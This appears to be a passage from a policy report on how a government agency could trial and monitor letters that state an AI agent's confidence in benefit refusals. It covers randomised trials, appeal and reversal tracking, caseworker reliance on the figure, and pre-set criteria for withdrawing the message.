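The most useful evidence for an agency is probably *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025), because it is about attempts to change behaviour. In 20 experiments with 16,114 people, researchers turned five real field studies into imagined scenarios. The scenarios nearly always predicted the direction of the effect, but were unreliable about its size. The agency could therefore use cheap scenarios to discard bad letters, but not to predict how many more people will appeal.

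Few studies measure what people do. In the meta-analysis *Not all AI is created equal*, 67 of the 440 effects were behavioural, 52 came from studies with real incentives and 21 from field settings. The average aversion to AI was somewhat weaker for behaviour (−0.14) than for other measures (−0.23), but the difference could be due to chance. Attitudes can also change when behaviour does not, as in the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues. However, its sample was designed to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations and could have missed smaller ones.

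The proposed test would still have some of these problems, since it involves a £10 loss and a period of one week rather than £2,000 and two months. But it should be a better guide than a few minutes of betting on fictional questions.

### A trial with real letters

The agency can then randomise letters among real claimants, as long as every version is accurate. This means the agency can't assign "95% certain" at random, but it could compare the specific letter with one that gives only the decision and the error rate.

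To see whether the right people appeal, the agency also has to find out which refusals were wrong. Only 22% are, so the groups would be uneven, and detecting an interaction of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 2,300 refusals with each letter. Checking all 4,600 files at £15 each would cost £69,000 and find about 1,000 people the agency owes money. The agency has to wait until the appeal period ends to see who appeals, but it should then check the files at once and pay everyone it owes, whether or not they appealed.

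Organizations can also run trials on their staff. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports an experiment during a real admissions cycle at a selective US college. Admissions officers reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. Their decisions hardly depended on which model's score they saw.

A trial that shows the confidence figure on only some of a caseworker's files may underestimate its effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who follows an algorithm more closely the more often she sees its recommendations. If caseworkers behave like this, the figure will influence them more once it appears on every file. The agency could instead show the figure throughout some offices and compare them with offices that don't have it. This design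 would need more cases, because claims handled in the same office tend to resemble each other.

### What to watch after release

The agency should record appeals and reversals for each level of stated confidence, alongside errors found in a random audit. The result for one year might be:

| Stated chance that the refusal is right | Refusals | Wrong, according to the audit | Appeals | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
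| 95% | 2,000 | 100 | 60 (3%) | 9 |
| 78% | 1,000 | 220 | 120 (12%) | 36 |
| 60% | 500 | 200 | 60 (12%) | 24 |

The figures are well calibrated, but claimants in the last row appeal no more often than those in the row above, even though they are nearly twice as likely to be owed money. They may not be reading the figure, or may not be able to act on it. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey of social media users in which 245 people had not appealed when a platform removed their content. Some did not know how to appeal, and others expected no response. The agency should phone a sample of claimants who did not appeal and ask what they thought the letter meant and why they took no action.

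Appeals alone would give a distorted picture. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the US health policy organisation KFF, reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals to approve treatment in advance, and that insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals. KFF notes that some of the original requests may just have lacked a document, so a reversal does not prove that the insurer made a mistake.

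Reversal rates also depend on the appeal process. According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), large insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, where an independent reviewer automatically checks any refusal that the insurer upholds. In two other markets without that check, they reversed 47% and 43%. The agency should publish counts as well as percentages, because a reversal rate of 0% could mean every appeal failed or nobody appealed.

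It should break these numbers down by language, disability, ethnicity and type of document. A letter may work well on average even if wrongly refused claimants who read little English never appeal. Complaints can show why, if staff record whether people misunderstood the figure, disbelieved it or could not find the appeal form.

How caseworkers handle doubtful files is the best sign of whether they use the confidence figure. If they spend 30 seconds each on a file marked 60% and one marked 95%, they have probably stopped reading the figure. Their decisions alone cannot show this, because a caseworker who reads the warning, checks the documents and agrees with the refusal records the same result as one who ignores the warning.

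### When to change or withdraw the message

The agency should decide before release what results would make it act, since it will be tempted to explain away bad ones later:

| Pattern | Response |
|---|---|
| An audit finds that the figure overstates how often refusals are right | Withdraw the figure until it is corrected, and write to people who may have given up an appeal because of it |
| Wrongly refused claimants appeal less than they did with the old letter | Withdraw the new letter |
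| Appeals rise equally against wrong and correct refusals | Keep the letter for now, but add the facts and reasons behind each decision |
| Wrongly refused claimants in one group appeal less than those in others | Change the wording or the appeal route for that group, and recheck its refusals in the meantime |
| Caseworkers treat doubtful and safe files alike | Give them more time, or require a check of the documents before they see the agent's answer |

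If wrongly refused claimants appeal less, the agency may mistake this for success, because complaints and costs also fall. Irlenbusch warns that acceptance by itself does not show that people are right to rely on a system, and a claimant who accepts a wrongful refusal is an example. Lower trust is not a reason to withdraw an accurate letter. If claimants used to believe that 95% of refusals were right and now know that 78% are, they should trust the agent less until the agency improves it.
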